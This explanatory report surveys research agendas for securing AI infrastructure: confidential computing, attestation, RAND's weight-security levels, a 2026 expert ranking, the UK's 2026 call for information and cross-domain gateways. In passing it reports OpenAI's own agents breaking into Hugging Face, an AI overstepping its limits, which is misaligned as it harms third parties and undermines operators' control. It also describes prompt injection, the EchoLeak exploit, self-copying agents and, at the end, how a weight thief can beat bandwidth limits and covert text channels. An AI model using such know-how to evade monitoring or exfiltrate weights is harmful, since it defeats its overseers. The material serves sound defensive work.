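# Research agendas for trusted and verifiable computing for AI

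## What trusted and verifiable computing means for AI

Trusted and verifiable computing for artificial intelligence covers methods that keep AI models and data secret while a computer processes them, and methods that let an outsider check what the computer ran. Most of the techniques are older than the current AI boom and come from work on secure processors, cryptography and the protection of government networks. Interest in applying them to AI has grown as models have become worth stealing, and as customers, regulators and rival states have looked for ways to check what companies say about how they run them. Since 2024, AI laboratories, governments and research funders have published lists of problems they want solved in this field, and some have funded the work.

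In security engineering, a trusted component is one whose failure would break the system's protection, whether or not it deserves confidence. In *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, a reference document for Internet engineers, Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues distinguish trust, which is a choice someone makes about a system, from trustworthiness, which is a quality of the system that may or may not justify that choice. The trusted computing base is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for a security claim to hold, and engineers generally try to keep it small.

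### Why models and data are exposed while in use

Encryption routinely protects files on a disk and data sent over a network, but computers usually have to decrypt data to process it. A language model consists mostly of its weights, the trained numbers that encode what it can do, and whoever copies them has the model. To answer a prompt, a machine turns the prompt into numbers and multiplies them by the weights, layer after layer. Ordinary arithmetic requires all these numbers to be unencrypted. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper from the security company Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, therefore starts from the premise that inference (running a finished model) requires full access to the inputs, outputs and weights. Training has the same weakness, since the machine must read unencrypted training examples while the weights take shape.

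On a normal server, all of this sits unencrypted in memory, where the operating system can read it. Cloud machines also run a hypervisor, which divides one physical computer among several customers and can read the memory each of them uses. Forough, Kogias and Haddadi (2026) point out in *When Agents Handle Secrets* that a cloud provider with hypervisor access reads the weights and the user's text in plaintext, whatever protections the application contains.

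An outside thief who breaks in over the network and gains administrator rights can see whatever an administrator sees. A cloud operator, or one of its employees, has those rights from the start. An insider at the AI laboratory may have legitimate access to the model weights, or to the systems that build the software handling them. A state can recruit or coerce any of these people, and may also reach the hardware, in the data centre or on its way there. RAND, a US research organisation, grades the protection of weights from SL1 to SL5 by how capable an attacker it can withstand. Pattern Labs and Anthropic summarise the top two levels as covering attackers from leading cyber-capable institutions and state-sponsored groups to the most capable nation-states.

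Even when no outsider is trying to steal anything, the parties to a query have reasons to be wary of one another. The model's owner wants to hide the weights from the cloud company and the customer. The customer wants to hide the prompts from both companies, and the cloud company would like to be able to show that it cannot see the weights or the prompts. To address these concerns, Pattern Labs and Anthropic assume that the attacker controls everything outside the protected region, including the host machine, the network and the storage. A design that is secure under this assumption protects equally well against a hacker who has taken over the host and against the host's rightful owner.

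### Confidentiality and integrity

Confidentiality means that nobody else can read the data or the model. Integrity means that the computation ran as claimed. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a survey of what cryptography and blockchains can offer AI, write integrity as an equation:

Output = Program(Input)

A customer who pays for a particular model wants assurance that the answer came from running that model, not a cheaper one, on their prompt, and that nobody altered the answer. A regulator may want similar assurance for different reasons. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* deals with how to be sure that software runs unaltered on a chip even though the hardware's operator has privileged access to it. Verifiable computing refers to methods that let a party check that a computation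 was done as claimed without redoing all of it.

A method can deliver either property alone. A public blockchain, a shared ledger that many computers maintain together, has strong integrity because every validating computer repeats every transaction, but by default any observer can read the inputs and results. Secure multiparty computation, described below, hides each participant's data but, as Allen and colleagues note, produces no proof of correct execution that an outsider could check later.

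In practice, though, secrecy often depends on integrity. Suppose a patient sends a medical question over a perfectly encrypted channel to what she believes is a trustworthy model, but the program that receives it forwards every prompt to an insurance company. She has lost her privacy even though no eavesdropper read her message. To keep her question private, she also needed to know which program would receive it.

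### Attestation, step by step

Bursell (2025), the executive director of an industry consortium, explains why attestation is needed in his talk *Security for AI with Confidential Computing*, using an audience member called Phil as an example. Bursell asks Phil to run a program in a protected environment, because he doesn't trust Phil not to interfere with it. Phil says he is running it there, but Bursell can't rely on this because he doesn't trust Phil. Attestation replaces Phil's word with signed evidence of which hardware, firmware and software the machine is running, and Bursell can check that evidence remotely.

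The evidence relies on hashing. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short number called its digest. Changing a single bit of the file gives a completely different digest, and for a good hash function, nobody knows how to construct another file with the same digest.

Fedorkow, Voit and Fitzgerald-McKay's *Remote Integrity Verification of Network Devices Containing Trusted Platform Modules* sets out the procedure for routers and switches; on servers, the same idea is called measured boot. When the machine powers on, a small piece of code runs first. It computes the digest of the firmware and only then starts it. The firmware measures the boot loader in the same way before launching it, the boot loader measures the operating system's kernel, and the kernel can then measure applications. Each stage writes the digest to a log and also sends it to a Trusted Platform Module (TPM),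 a security chip. Ordinary software cannot overwrite the chip's registers and can only "extend" them. To extend a register, the chip joins the old value to the new digest, hashes the pair and stores the result.

new register value = hash(old register value, new digest)

The final value thus depends on every component in the chain and on their order.

To check the measurements later, a verifier on a separate machine sends a random number that it has not used before. The TPM returns a "quote", a statement containing the register values and that random number, signed with a private key that never leaves the chip. The fresh number stops an attacker from replaying an old quote recorded before the machine was compromised. The verifier confirms the signature and the certificate behind it, which usually leads back to the manufacturer. It recomputes the chain from the log and compares the result with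 the signed register. Then it compares each digest in the log with a list of approved values, normally supplied by the software's publisher.

A toy example shows why a change to a single component is detectable. Real digests run to dozens of digits, so the example uses small numbers. Each extension multiplies the register's old value by 31, adds the new digest, divides the result by 97 and keeps the remainder. The register starts at 0. In the right-hand columns, someone has tampered with the boot loader, changing its digest from 45 to 46.

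| Component measured | Approved digest | Register | Digest on altered machine | Register |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Boot loader | 45 | 29 | 46 | 30 |
| Kernel | 30 | 56 | 30 | 87 |

The firmware records the bad loader's digest before the loader runs, so the signed quote contains 87 instead of the 56 the verifier expects, even though the kernel is unchanged. If the attacker leaves the log unaltered, the recomputed chain gives 87, but the loader's digest, 46, is not on the approved list. If he changes the log entry to 45, the recomputed chain gives 56, which does not match the quote.

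The loader still reports the kernel's digest, so in the toy example it can bring the register back to 56 by falsely reporting 96 instead of 30. The scheme depends on the fact that nobody knows how to find such a compensating number for a real hash function.

Measured boot also depends on the code that takes the first measurement. As Fedorkow and colleagues acknowledge, that code cannot be checked by measurement because nothing ran before it, so the verifier has to trust the manufacturer. Measured boot is also evidence only of what the machine started, and an attacker who later takes over a running program does not change those digests. Fedorkow and colleagues exclude continuous checking of running software from their scope. MITRE's *Annex C Threat Model* (2026) is part of a framework for continuous attestation in confidential computing that was still a public review draft in July 2026.

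For AI workloads, the chip can measure the protected program as well as the boot sequence. In the version Bursell describes, the processor hashes the program's memory and signs the hash with keys traceable to the chip's manufacturer, such as Intel, AMD or Nvidia. A separate attestation service then checks the signed hash. A model's owner can withhold the decryption key for the weights until the machine passes this check.

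### Five kinds of protection, and whom the user still has to trust

A **trusted execution environment** (TEE), or secure enclave, is a region of a processor that hardware isolates from the machine's operating system and operator. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* describes an engine that encrypts data before they enter memory and decrypts them only when the computation needs them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic, following the Confidential Computing Consortium's *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022), define confidential computing as the protection of data in use by computing inside an attested, hardware-based TEE. Confidential inference applies this to a running model, so that the operator of the machines cannot read the prompts or, in some designs, the weights. Allen and colleagues report an overhead below 7% for a model with 8 billion parameters.

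The user has to trust the chip maker, its signing keys and whoever guards the building. The user must also trust that there are no exploitable side channels, which are unintended signals, such as timing or memory traffic, that reveal secrets. Allen and colleagues stress that server TEEs are designed to resist software attacks, and that cloud providers must keep physical attackers away. The user therefore still has to trust the cloud operator in part, although the TEE was supposed to make that unnecessary. These TEEs also fall short of SL4 and SL5, the top levels of RAND's scale, which call for TEEs with protection against physical attack.

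**Fully homomorphic encryption** (FHE) allows computation on data without decrypting it. The customer encrypts a prompt, the server computes on the encrypted version, and only the customer's key can decrypt the answer. Secrecy depends on the mathematics of the encryption, correct software and the customer keeping the key safe, not on trusting the server. Plain FHE gives no assurance that the server computed the agreed function. Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged in 2025 that FHE was too immature for inference at the scale and speed AI services need. Forough and colleagues put the overhead of FHE and multiparty computation at two to four orders of magnitude (100 to 10,000 times).

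In **secure multiparty computation** (MPC), several parties compute a joint result without showing each other their inputs. Hospitals could use it to train a model together without revealing their patient records to each other. Users have to trust that enough of the participants will not collude, and how many is enough depends on the protocol. MPC is also slow. Allen and colleagues regard a system called PUMA as the state of the art for language models, and they cite its speed as about five minutes per token (roughly a fragment of a word) on a model with 7 billion parameters.

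A **zero-knowledge proof** is a short proof that a statement is true, such as that a given model produced a given output, and it reveals nothing else. A company can publish a commitment to its weights, a kind of digest that binds the company to them without disclosing them, and then prove that an answer came from those weights. The checker relies only on cryptography and doesn't have to trust a chip maker or a partner. Someone still has to establish that the committed weights are those of the model the company advertises. The proof also hides nothing from the machine that produces it, which works with the unencrypted weights.

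**Adversarial defence.** Some attackers don't need access to the machine running a model. They send the model inputs crafted to make it misbehave, or hide instructions in a document it will read (prompt injection). Others use a model's answers to queries to recover its parameters or behaviour (model extraction). Developers respond with filters, query limits and training against known attacks. The evidence that these defences work comes mostly from testing, so users have to trust that the attacks developers tried resemble future ones.

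### What a TEE does not do

A TEE shields a workload from its host but does not ensure that the workload itself behaves well. Attestation only confirms which program is running, so an enclave program that copies every prompt to an advertiser will pass if its digest is on the approved list. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that the enclave program must decrypt both weights and prompts to do its job, so a bug or a planted line of code could leak them. They want all the parties to be able to audit the source code, and they want a reproducible build so that anyone can compile that source and get exactly the binary that the chip attests.

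Verifying that Output = Program(Input) also doesn't show that a model is safe, since the equation holds even when the model gives dangerous advice or obeys a stranger's instructions. Forough and colleagues cite EchoLeak, a 2025 exploit in which a single malicious email could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant leak sensitive data without the user doing anything. A TEE would have faithfully executed the assistant, including the steps that leaked the data. Forough and colleagues rightly describe their own security goals as narrower than full agent safety.

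ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, concludes that confidential computing is not sufficient on its own to secure an entire system, and that the field lacks mature software for tying the delivery of secrets to attestation. The Confidential Computing Consortium's *3 Degrees of Confidential Computing* (2026), whose lead editor works for Nvidia, likewise rejects the idea of a single control and holds that the benefits grow with how deeply a customer integrates the technology. Because the consortium exists to promote confidential computing, its rejection of a single control carries some weight, but its case for deeper integration also encourages customers to buy more.

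Deciding what information may leave the protected environment is a separate problem. Governments that run both secret and open networks use cross-domain solutions, which are devices or systems that control what information may pass between networks of different trust levels. These depend on correct filtering rules, which are easier to write for a fixed data format than for free text from a language model.

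### Agendas, calls for information and funding calls

The documents that set priorities in this field differ in what they commit people to do. A published agenda, such as the one OpenAI issued in 2024, lists problems that its authors consider important. It takes little effort to write and binds nobody, including them. A call for information, such as the UK's 2026 call on secure AI infrastructure, is a government request for evidence and views that offers no funding. Companies that reply may know the technology better than officials do, but they may also hope to sell it to the government. A funding call invites bids for money and normally specifies what the winners must deliver, so outsiders can check the results against those requirements.

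## OpenAI's list of 2024 and the expert ranking of 2026

OpenAI's post *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (3 May 2024) lists six measures that the company wanted industry, researchers and governments to develop. It starts from the premise that weights are hard to protect because they have to stay online. The owner of a valuable cryptographic key can keep it on a disconnected machine and rarely take it out, but weights stored that way are almost useless because customers need to query them and researchers need to train them.

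| Measure | What OpenAI wanted |
|---|---|
| Trusted computing for AI accelerators | Chips that can prove what they are, and weights that stay encrypted until they reach those chips |
| Network and tenant isolation | Systems that can work offline, and no route to the weights for other cloud customers or the cloud company's own engineers |
| Operational and physical security | Guards, two-person rules and a ban on carrying storage devices in or out, plus research on remote kill switches and tamper-evident systems |
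| AI-specific audits | Security standards written for AI, and checks that infrastructure providers meet them |
| AI for cyber defence | Models that help defenders sift through more signals than human analysts can |
| Resilience, redundancy and research | Overlapping controls, and research into ways around all of the above |

The first measure was a request to the makers of accelerators, the chips (usually graphics processing units, or GPUs) that do most of a model's arithmetic. OpenAI wanted each GPU to be able to attest that it was genuine and unaltered. It also wanted each GPU to have its own cryptographic identity, so that a laboratory could encrypt weights for a particular chip or group of chips. The manufacturer therefore has to build a private key into every GPU, certify the matching public key, and add circuits that measure the firmware and decrypt incoming data. The host computer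 can then pass the weights along but cannot read them, and a thief who copies its disk gets only encrypted files. Customers could also encrypt their prompts for the same chips.

CPUs had offered similar features for years, but the first GPU versions were just reaching the market. OpenAI acknowledged that the CPU versions had had vulnerabilities and that success on GPUs was "far from given".

The post also sets out what OpenAI, as a customer, wants from its suppliers. Chip makers would have to do most of the work on the first measure, and data-centre operators much of the work on the next two. Even the audits are of OpenAI's computing suppliers, to assure AI developers that their intellectual property is safe there. OpenAI set no deadlines and offered no new money, though it invited researchers to apply to its existing grant programme for cybersecurity.

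### What OpenAI has done since

OpenAI has continued to recruit for trusted computing and to ask for hardware safeguards. It has advertised for a *Hardware Platform Security Architect* to align new hardware with its trusted computing requirements. According to TechRadar's *The models are really devious*, Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, has called for kill switches in AI clusters, monitoring for abnormal behaviour, and secure execution paths in processors and accelerators.

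OpenAI has reported more concrete work on isolation. In June 2024 it described the defences of its research supercomputers in *Securing research infrastructure for advanced AI*. According to Maginative's *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure*, several people have to approve access to unreleased weights, and the network restricts outgoing traffic. For data centres in partner countries, OpenAI promises that nobody will access the weights without its direct approval.

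Two of the measures, isolation and kill switches, have since gained a second purpose, which is to contain AI models themselves. In 2024 OpenAI wanted them mainly to stop intruders and disloyal staff. In July 2026 its own AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. SecurityWeek reported the following month that OpenAI was moving workloads that run model-generated code into stronger sandboxes, which are closed environments for untrusted programs. Ho's kill switches are also a precaution against models that misbehave. The same risk complicates the fifth measure, because a model skilled enough to help defenders can also attack.

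There is less visible progress on the remaining measures. OpenAI's *Security on the path to AGI* again names defence in depth as one of the company's strategies. On audits, a group of experts concluded in 2026 that regulators and companies still lacked practical ways to check compliance with AI security standards.

### RAND's five levels and the work on the highest

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) examines the theft of weights from the attacker's side. Five RAND researchers and Dan Lahav of Pattern Labs wrote it after interviewing 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at frontier AI companies. They focused on weights because a thief who has them avoids nearly all the expense of making a model. They cite training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and estimate that running a stolen model would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens.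 Weights are also easier to guard than ideas because they take up terabytes, while an engineer can memorize a model's architecture.

RAND's catalogue of attack routes has 38 entries in nine categories, according to *Picking AI's Brain*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells. They include software flaws, stolen credentials, supply-chain attacks, break-ins and spying. RAND included a route if it found a real case, if most of the experts who commented thought the attack was likely to emerge, or if several experts vouched for non-public cases. It then averaged the experts' estimates of how feasible each route was for five classes of attacker.

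The security levels correspond to those classes. SL1 should stop amateurs, and SL2 should stop professional hackers looking for easy targets. SL3 should stop criminal syndicates and insiders. SL4 should stop standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions, and SL5 should stop the top-priority operations of the best of them.

RAND urged AI companies to adopt confidential computing to protect weights in use, but conceded that this was harder to implement than RAND's other urgent recommendations. Confidential computing would also close only some of the 38 routes, and would do little against an employee bribed to approve malicious code for the enclave.

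Much of the later work concerns SL5. Sella Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* called for a national effort to reach it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes a group of more than 50 participants, including chip suppliers and data-centre operators, who are drafting a roadmap and a standard. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published a first version of the standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, in May 2026.

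*Security Architecture* describes the standard's design, which keeps weights in enclaves, here meaning guarded parts of a data centre rather than regions of a chip. A physical limit on bandwidth at the boundary slows theft even if every other defence fails. If the weights occupy 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits, and the boundary lets out 1 million bits per second, copying them out would take about six months. An answer of a few thousand characters would still take only a fraction of a second to send.

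The limit also makes it hard to train one model across several sites, and *Open Questions*, a companion document, invites ideas for doing so by carrying encrypted storage devices between them. The document leaves open whether accelerators that meet SL5's hardware requirements will be available in time. So the chips at the top of OpenAI's 2024 list were still in doubt two years later, at least for defending against the strongest attackers.

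Securing the weights may not be enough to protect a laboratory's lead. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), extends RAND's security levels to the techniques behind the models. They note that better algorithms halved the computing needed for a given performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. They identify 44 ways to obtain such techniques, and their experts thought human routes, including careless conversation, were highly feasible for every class of attacker. Trusted hardware does not protect against these human routes. Protection at the two highest levels might require shielded rooms, government-standard vetting and limits on researchers' travel.

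### How the experts voted in 2026

In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) compared protecting weights with many other things AI security might need, from government policy to safer code. They invited 30 people to initial interviews. Five accepted, and their interviews helped produce a list of 60 possible projects. Fourteen people then attended a workshop, seven from industry, four from government and three from civil society. The participants proposed additions, the researchers merged duplicates, and the participants scored each project's importance from 1 to 5. Seven more experts estimated how much work each of the resulting 68 projects would take, and two researchers counted existing efforts in public sources.

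The researchers converted the scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 into −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100 before averaging them. They based these values on the wording of the guide that participants had used. They then calculated:

Cost-effectiveness = average importance / (average effort × (existing efforts + 1))

The extra 1 stands for the new project, on the assumption that every effort contributes equally.

Participants ranked a national strategy to deter the theft and sabotage of AI first for importance, followed by information sharing and permission frameworks for AI agents. Confidential computing came fourth, a tamper-proof secure weight module eighth and formal verification ninth. None of the last three made the top ten for cost-effectiveness. A hub for security resources ranked first for cost-effectiveness but far lower for importance.

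Gekker and colleagues publish averages and standard deviations for 20 projects, but not the individual votes. For the five projects below, only one combination of votes produces the published figures on the converted scale.

| Project | Votes for 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 | Plain average | Importance | Cost-effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterrence strategy | 4, 2, 2, 1, 0 | 4.00 | 46.89 | 0.18 |
| Confidential computing | 4, 7, 0, 0, 0 | 4.36 | 42.73 | 0.02 |
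| Secure weight module | 4, 6, 2, 1, 0 | 4.00 | 35.54 | 0.03 |
| Formal verification | 3, 5, 2, 0, 0 | 4.10 | 35.20 | 0.03 |
| Resource hub | 1, 1, 5, 4, 1 | 2.75 | 8.75 | 2.29 |

Confidential computing received four 5s, seven 4s and nothing lower, and its plain average is the highest of the 20. It finished behind deterrence, which also received four 5s, because only nine people voted on deterrence and the conversion makes a 5 worth ten times as much as a 4. Changing one of confidential computing's 4s to a 5 would have put it first, and changing one of its 5s to a 4 would have put it ninth. The conversion is defensible if participants meant a 5 to be worth that much more than a 4, but with so few votes the exact rank means little, and the participants' agreement that confidential computing matters is better evidence.

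Confidential computing also has the lowest cost-effectiveness of the 20. Dividing importance by cost-effectiveness gives the formula's denominator, which is effort multiplied by the number of efforts, including the new one. It is about 4 for the resource hub and roughly 2,000 for confidential computing, which is difficult and already attracts large companies. A small funder might reasonably conclude that its money would achieve more elsewhere. However, the formula assumes that all efforts compete for the same fixed benefit. It therefore probably undervalues work such as a common attestation format, which would become more useful as more companies built confidential systems.

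### The sample and the conflicts of interest

The mix of sectors makes it less likely that the ranking reflects one company's wishes. However, the researchers recruited through professional networks, which they acknowledge could bias the sample. They classify the workshop participants' expertise as cybersecurity and AI, policy and national security, or both. Hardware engineering is not a category, even though confidential computing and the secure weight module depend on it.

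Three of the paper's 12 authors work for Irregular, the new name of Pattern Labs, and two of them are founders who own shares. Irregular sells simulated attacks, evaluations and audits, and the paper recommends more of all three. Irregular's staff also helped design the interviews and the workshop. A fourth author, Everett Smith, co-founded Watertight AI, which makes tools for overseeing AI agents. According to the disclosure statement, the recommendations on agents, including the one on formal verification, could expand the market for such tools.

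RAND responded by appointing peer reviewers with no financial interest in the recommendations and showing them the disclosure before they began. It asked them whether the method favoured the conflicted parties and whether the evidence supported the recommendations. This is a serious safeguard, but reviewers cannot rerun a workshop with different participants or a different list of projects, and the disclosure includes the reviewers' instructions but not their answers. The scores are somewhat reassuring, because participants gave specifications for simulated attacks, a service close to Irregular's core business, only 18.00 for importance. That project ranked second for cost-effectiveness because of the formula.

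For confidential computing, shared views may be a bigger problem than money. The chapter claims that leading laboratories have "independently identified" the technology as essential, citing OpenAI's post, Google DeepMind's safety framework and the 2025 paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic. The agreement is real, but the documents behind it come partly from the same people. Irregular co-wrote the 2025 paper under its old name, Pattern Labs, and Sella Nevo and Lahav worked on both RAND's security levels and the 2026 agenda.

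### Confidential computing

Chip makers and cloud companies already sell TEEs, so the chapter on confidential computing is mostly about getting from products to working systems. Gekker and colleagues report that OpenAI is working with Microsoft, and Anthropic with Amazon, to bring it to AI services, and they call the gap between demonstrations and production systems substantial. (A later section covers the systems already in use.)

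Some of the obstacles arise from the secrecy itself. Engineers usually diagnose a faulty server by looking at its memory and logs, but they may be unable to do this on a confidential server without defeating its purpose, so they need monitoring tools that reveal faults but not prompts or weights. Companies also have to manage encryption keys for large numbers of chips. Every software update changes the digest reported during attestation, so companies have to build attestation into their release process.

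The authors propose four projects. Engineers could join partnerships between laboratories and cloud companies, or build tools for them. They could write a common format for attestation, since each manufacturer's TEE currently requires its own verification. They could measure how much confidential computing slows different models and chips. They could also extend confidential computing to training, where the machines hold proprietary data, unpublished methods and partly trained models. The authors advise building for chips that exist today, which makes these projects realistic but means that other defences are needed against the strongest attackers.

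### How a secure weight module would work

The workshop participants voted on a "tamper-proof secure enclave for storing and using" weights. The chapter that followed develops this idea into a proposed device, the secure weight module. Companies already protect cryptographic keys with a simpler device called a hardware security module, which holds a key, signs data its owner submits and never releases the key. A secure weight module would hold a model in the same way, accepting prompts and returning answers.

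The owner would send the weights only after the module had passed attestation, and the device would store them in write-once memory. Prompts, intermediate results and answers would occupy separate memory. Fixed pathways between the two areas would let the chip calculate with the weights but not copy them out. The chip would have only the instructions needed for inference. A separate monitor would watch for invalid operations, and the module would erase its secrets if someone tried to open it.

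The module would differ from a TEE mainly in having no operating system, hypervisor or drivers, so its trusted computing base would be much smaller. Even an advanced TEE deployment relies on dozens of components, and a flaw in any one of them can expose the weights. It might also be possible to verify a simple, fixed-purpose chip mathematically, which is probably impractical for a commercial processor with billions of transistors.

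Nobody has built such a module. Hardware security modules contain fairly simple chips, whereas this design needs the computing power of a full GPU inside a sealed case. The usual US standard for tamper resistance, FIPS 140-3, does not explicitly cover attacks by nation-states. Gekker and colleagues cite estimates that protection against such attacks would take 18 months to four years to develop, and they think the complete module is several years from production. They suggest that the security measures should slow the module by less than 10%. Frontier models occupy terabytes, so one model would probably need many modules with protected links between them. Write-once storage also seems awkward for companies that revise their models often.

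Someone must also decide who generates and holds the keys. With TEEs, the chip maker does this by default, but a government relying on the module might want a different arrangement.

The module would not stop an attacker from training a copy of the model on its answers. To make this harder, the interface could return only the few most likely tokens, withhold the model's reasoning, add random noise or check for suspicious patterns of queries. Most of these measures would make the service less useful to honest customers. The paper calls such extraction an open problem that must be solved to get the full benefit of the module.

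### Formal verification

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system satisfies a precise specification in every case the specification covers. Workshop participants voted on a narrower item than the chapter's title suggests, namely provable ways to stop an AI system that does not share its developers' aims from taking specific actions, such as copying itself to an outside computer. The chapter argues that AI agents will soon be too numerous and too fast for people to watch, and that some may look for weaknesses in the systems around them.

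One proposed project is to prove a limit on how much data can leave a network. Suppose a gateway may release no more than 100 megabytes a day. It keeps a running total and sends a file only if the new total will not exceed 100. The total starts at 0, and no permitted file can push it past 100, so the limit holds for every sequence of files, including ones nobody thought to test. A real proof would also need to cover the code that keeps the total, and the limit would not hold for the network if data could leave by a route the specification omitted.

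The other projects apply similar reasoning to larger systems. Researchers could prove that agents sharing a computer can pass each other only a limited amount of information, or that audit logs are complete. They could check that software rewritten by an AI behaves exactly like the original. They could also prove that programs cannot bypass the interfaces between them, which would require verified compilers or language runtimes.

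Companies running their own agents do not need to hide the work from the data-centre operator, so their gateways can inspect traffic that a confidential system would conceal. The two priorities therefore conflict when a laboratory wants both to keep its model secret from the operator and to monitor what the model sends out.

Few engineers have known how to use formal verification, and writing verified software has taken enormous labour. Gekker and colleagues expect AI coding agents to greatly reduce this labour. This is plausible, since a computer can check a finished proof regardless of how it was found, but the chapter gives no measurements of how much labour agents would save. Engineers would still have to decide what to prove, and an agent cannot tell them whether a specification leaves out something important.

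## The UK's 2026 call for information on secure AI infrastructure

The UK government's *Secure AI infrastructure*, published on 29 January 2026, sought evidence from companies and researchers on how to protect the computers that run advanced AI. The evidence was meant to steer a joint research programme set up by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), its AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the state's adviser on cyber defence. Unlike OpenAI, which wrote its 2024 list as a customer addressing suppliers, the government wrote as a possible sponsor of research and a promoter of British industry that wants the UK to be a trusted place to develop and run frontier AI.

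The call names four threats. Attackers might steal models, including their weights. They might access sensitive data that the models process. They might also change a system's behaviour or disrupt its service. The fourth threat is that autonomous agents might compromise systems and security measures through their own actions, without an outside attacker.

### What the government wanted to know

The government asked respondents how they assess these risks and which technologies could reduce them. For each technology, it asked whether it was a concept, a prototype or deployable today, and when it might reach production. It also asked how much the technology would cost, how much it would slow systems down, and how much extra work it would create for operators.

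The call also asked which measures operators could retrofit and which they would have to build in from the start. A data centre owner can add a bandwidth limit or better logging to a running cluster, but can't add a private key and attestation circuits to a GPU that was made without them. The answers would help separate the ideas that officials could test within months from those that depend on chip makers.

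On assurance, the government asked what evidence or testing would build confidence in each proposal. However, it asked for high-level, unclassified responses of at most five pages, plus optional annexes. A supplier could claim in that space that its product is ready, but would have little room for the evidence others would need to check the claim.

The government also asked who would buy stronger security, how much risk buyers would accept, and how much investment the threats justify. These questions matter because a laboratory whose model weights are stolen bears only part of the harm. A hostile state could use the model against people who have no connection with the laboratory, so a company that considers only its own losses will probably buy less protection than the public would want. This is a reasonable argument for public money, but the government offered none through the call, which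 it described as "not a procurement or funding competition".

Respondents had 30 days, until 23:59 on 28 February, which techUK's *Government seeks views on opportunities and challenges in secure AI infrastructure* (2026) noted was a Saturday. HackerOne's *Response to UK Secure AI Infrastructure Call for Information* (2026) and the Confidential Computing Consortium's reply are both dated 27 February.

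### The eight research areas

| Area | What the programme may explore |
|---|---|
| Commodity cross-domain solutions | Adapting high-assurance gateways between networks to AI workloads while keeping performance |
| Trusted computing foundations | Secure boot, identity and attestation, covering everything from hardware to weights and agent components |
| Digital rights management | Preventing unauthorised copying of weights, and checking that a system runs exactly the approved ones |
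| Verifiable confidential compute | Confidential computing suited to AI, with better resistance to side channels and stronger assurance |
| Advanced cryptography | Techniques that reduce the exposure of data and models, and practical ways to deploy them |
| Protective monitoring of interconnects | Detecting and stopping intruders and data theft on the fast links between accelerators, servers and storage |
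| Observability and telemetry | Visibility across whole AI systems, to detect anomalies and investigate incidents |
| Adversarial machine learning defence | Preventing a model's answers from revealing the model or its data |

Trusted computing was also first on OpenAI's list, and the experts in the 2026 workshop rated confidential computing highly. The call lists rights management and interconnect monitoring separately, while OpenAI treated them as parts of larger problems. None of the eight areas covers guards, staff vetting or tamper-proof cases, which OpenAI and the SL5 standard both treat as necessary. Britain has a separate agency for physical and personnel security, which may explain the omission.

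The government gives no evidence for choosing these eight areas over others. It says the UK has extensive "sovereign capabilities" in trusted computing and cross-domain solutions, the first two areas on its list. Asking established suppliers to adapt their existing products is a sensible way to get results quickly, but it also means that the list partly reflects what British companies can sell.

### Cross-domain solutions

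An ordinary firewall enforces its rules in software, and a flaw in that software can open the connection in both directions. The cross-domain solutions that governments place between secret and open networks often use hardware to control which way data can move. In a one-way link, or data diode, a fibre connects a machine that has only a light transmitter to one that has only a receiver. A software fault cannot send data backwards, because the receiving end has no transmitter.

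Most network software relies on the receiver confirming each delivery, which a diode prevents. Machines on either side of the diode therefore have to imitate the missing half of the exchange, and the sender has to add redundant data so that the receiver can recover lost data without a retransmission.

An AI service must receive prompts and return answers, so it needs a one-way link in each direction. Together the links form a two-way connection, so security depends on checking the content that crosses them. In a typical design, a gateway ends the incoming connection, extracts the content and rewrites it in a much simpler format. A small program or circuit then checks the simplified version against fixed rules before passing it on. Converting a complicated document to plain text usually removes malicious code hidden in its format, but it does not remove a prompt injection, because the harm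 lies in the meaning of the words.

Outgoing text is also hard to check. A gateway can require each answer to match a request, stay under a maximum length and use only ordinary characters. It can't reliably detect whether the word choices in a harmless-looking paragraph encode a few of the model's weights. The gateway can limit this leakage but can't eliminate it.

The severity of the throughput problem depends on where the operator puts the boundary. If a model writes 50 tokens a second to each user, at about four bytes per token, each conversation needs 1,600 bits per second. A link of 10 megabits per second could then carry about 6,000 conversations, ignoring overheads. Loading a terabyte of new weights through a gateway that handles 1 gigabit per second would take a little over two hours, which most companies could tolerate. During training, each server may exchange hundreds of gigabits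 per second with the others. Checking content at that speed would probably be impractical, so the whole training cluster has to sit on one side of the boundary.

### How long a stolen model takes to leave

A gateway can also slow the theft of weights by limiting bandwidth, as the SL5 standard does, though a thief has ways to speed up the copying. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, occupies 8 trillion bits, or 1 terabyte. The time needed to copy it out is:

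Time = (parameters × bits per parameter) / (link speed × number of links × share of each link used)

Over a single 10-megabit-per-second link, this gives 800,000 seconds, or about 9.3 days. A thief can change most of the other terms.

| Method | Time |
|---|---|
| Full copy, using the whole link | 9.3 days |
| Compression that loses nothing and saves 20% | 7.4 days |
| Rounding each parameter to 4 bits | 4.6 days |
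| Full copy, split across ten such links | 22 hours |
| 4-bit copy, split across ten such links | 11 hours |
| Full copy, using 5% of one link | 185 days |

Ordinary compression saves little because trained weights look fairly random. Rounding saves more but somewhat lowers the stolen model's quality. Splitting the copy speeds up the theft only if each part has its own allowance. If the operator limits the total, ten streams over the same link each get a tenth of the capacity, and the theft still takes 9.3 days. Splitting can still help the thief avoid attention, since many small transfers look more like normal use.

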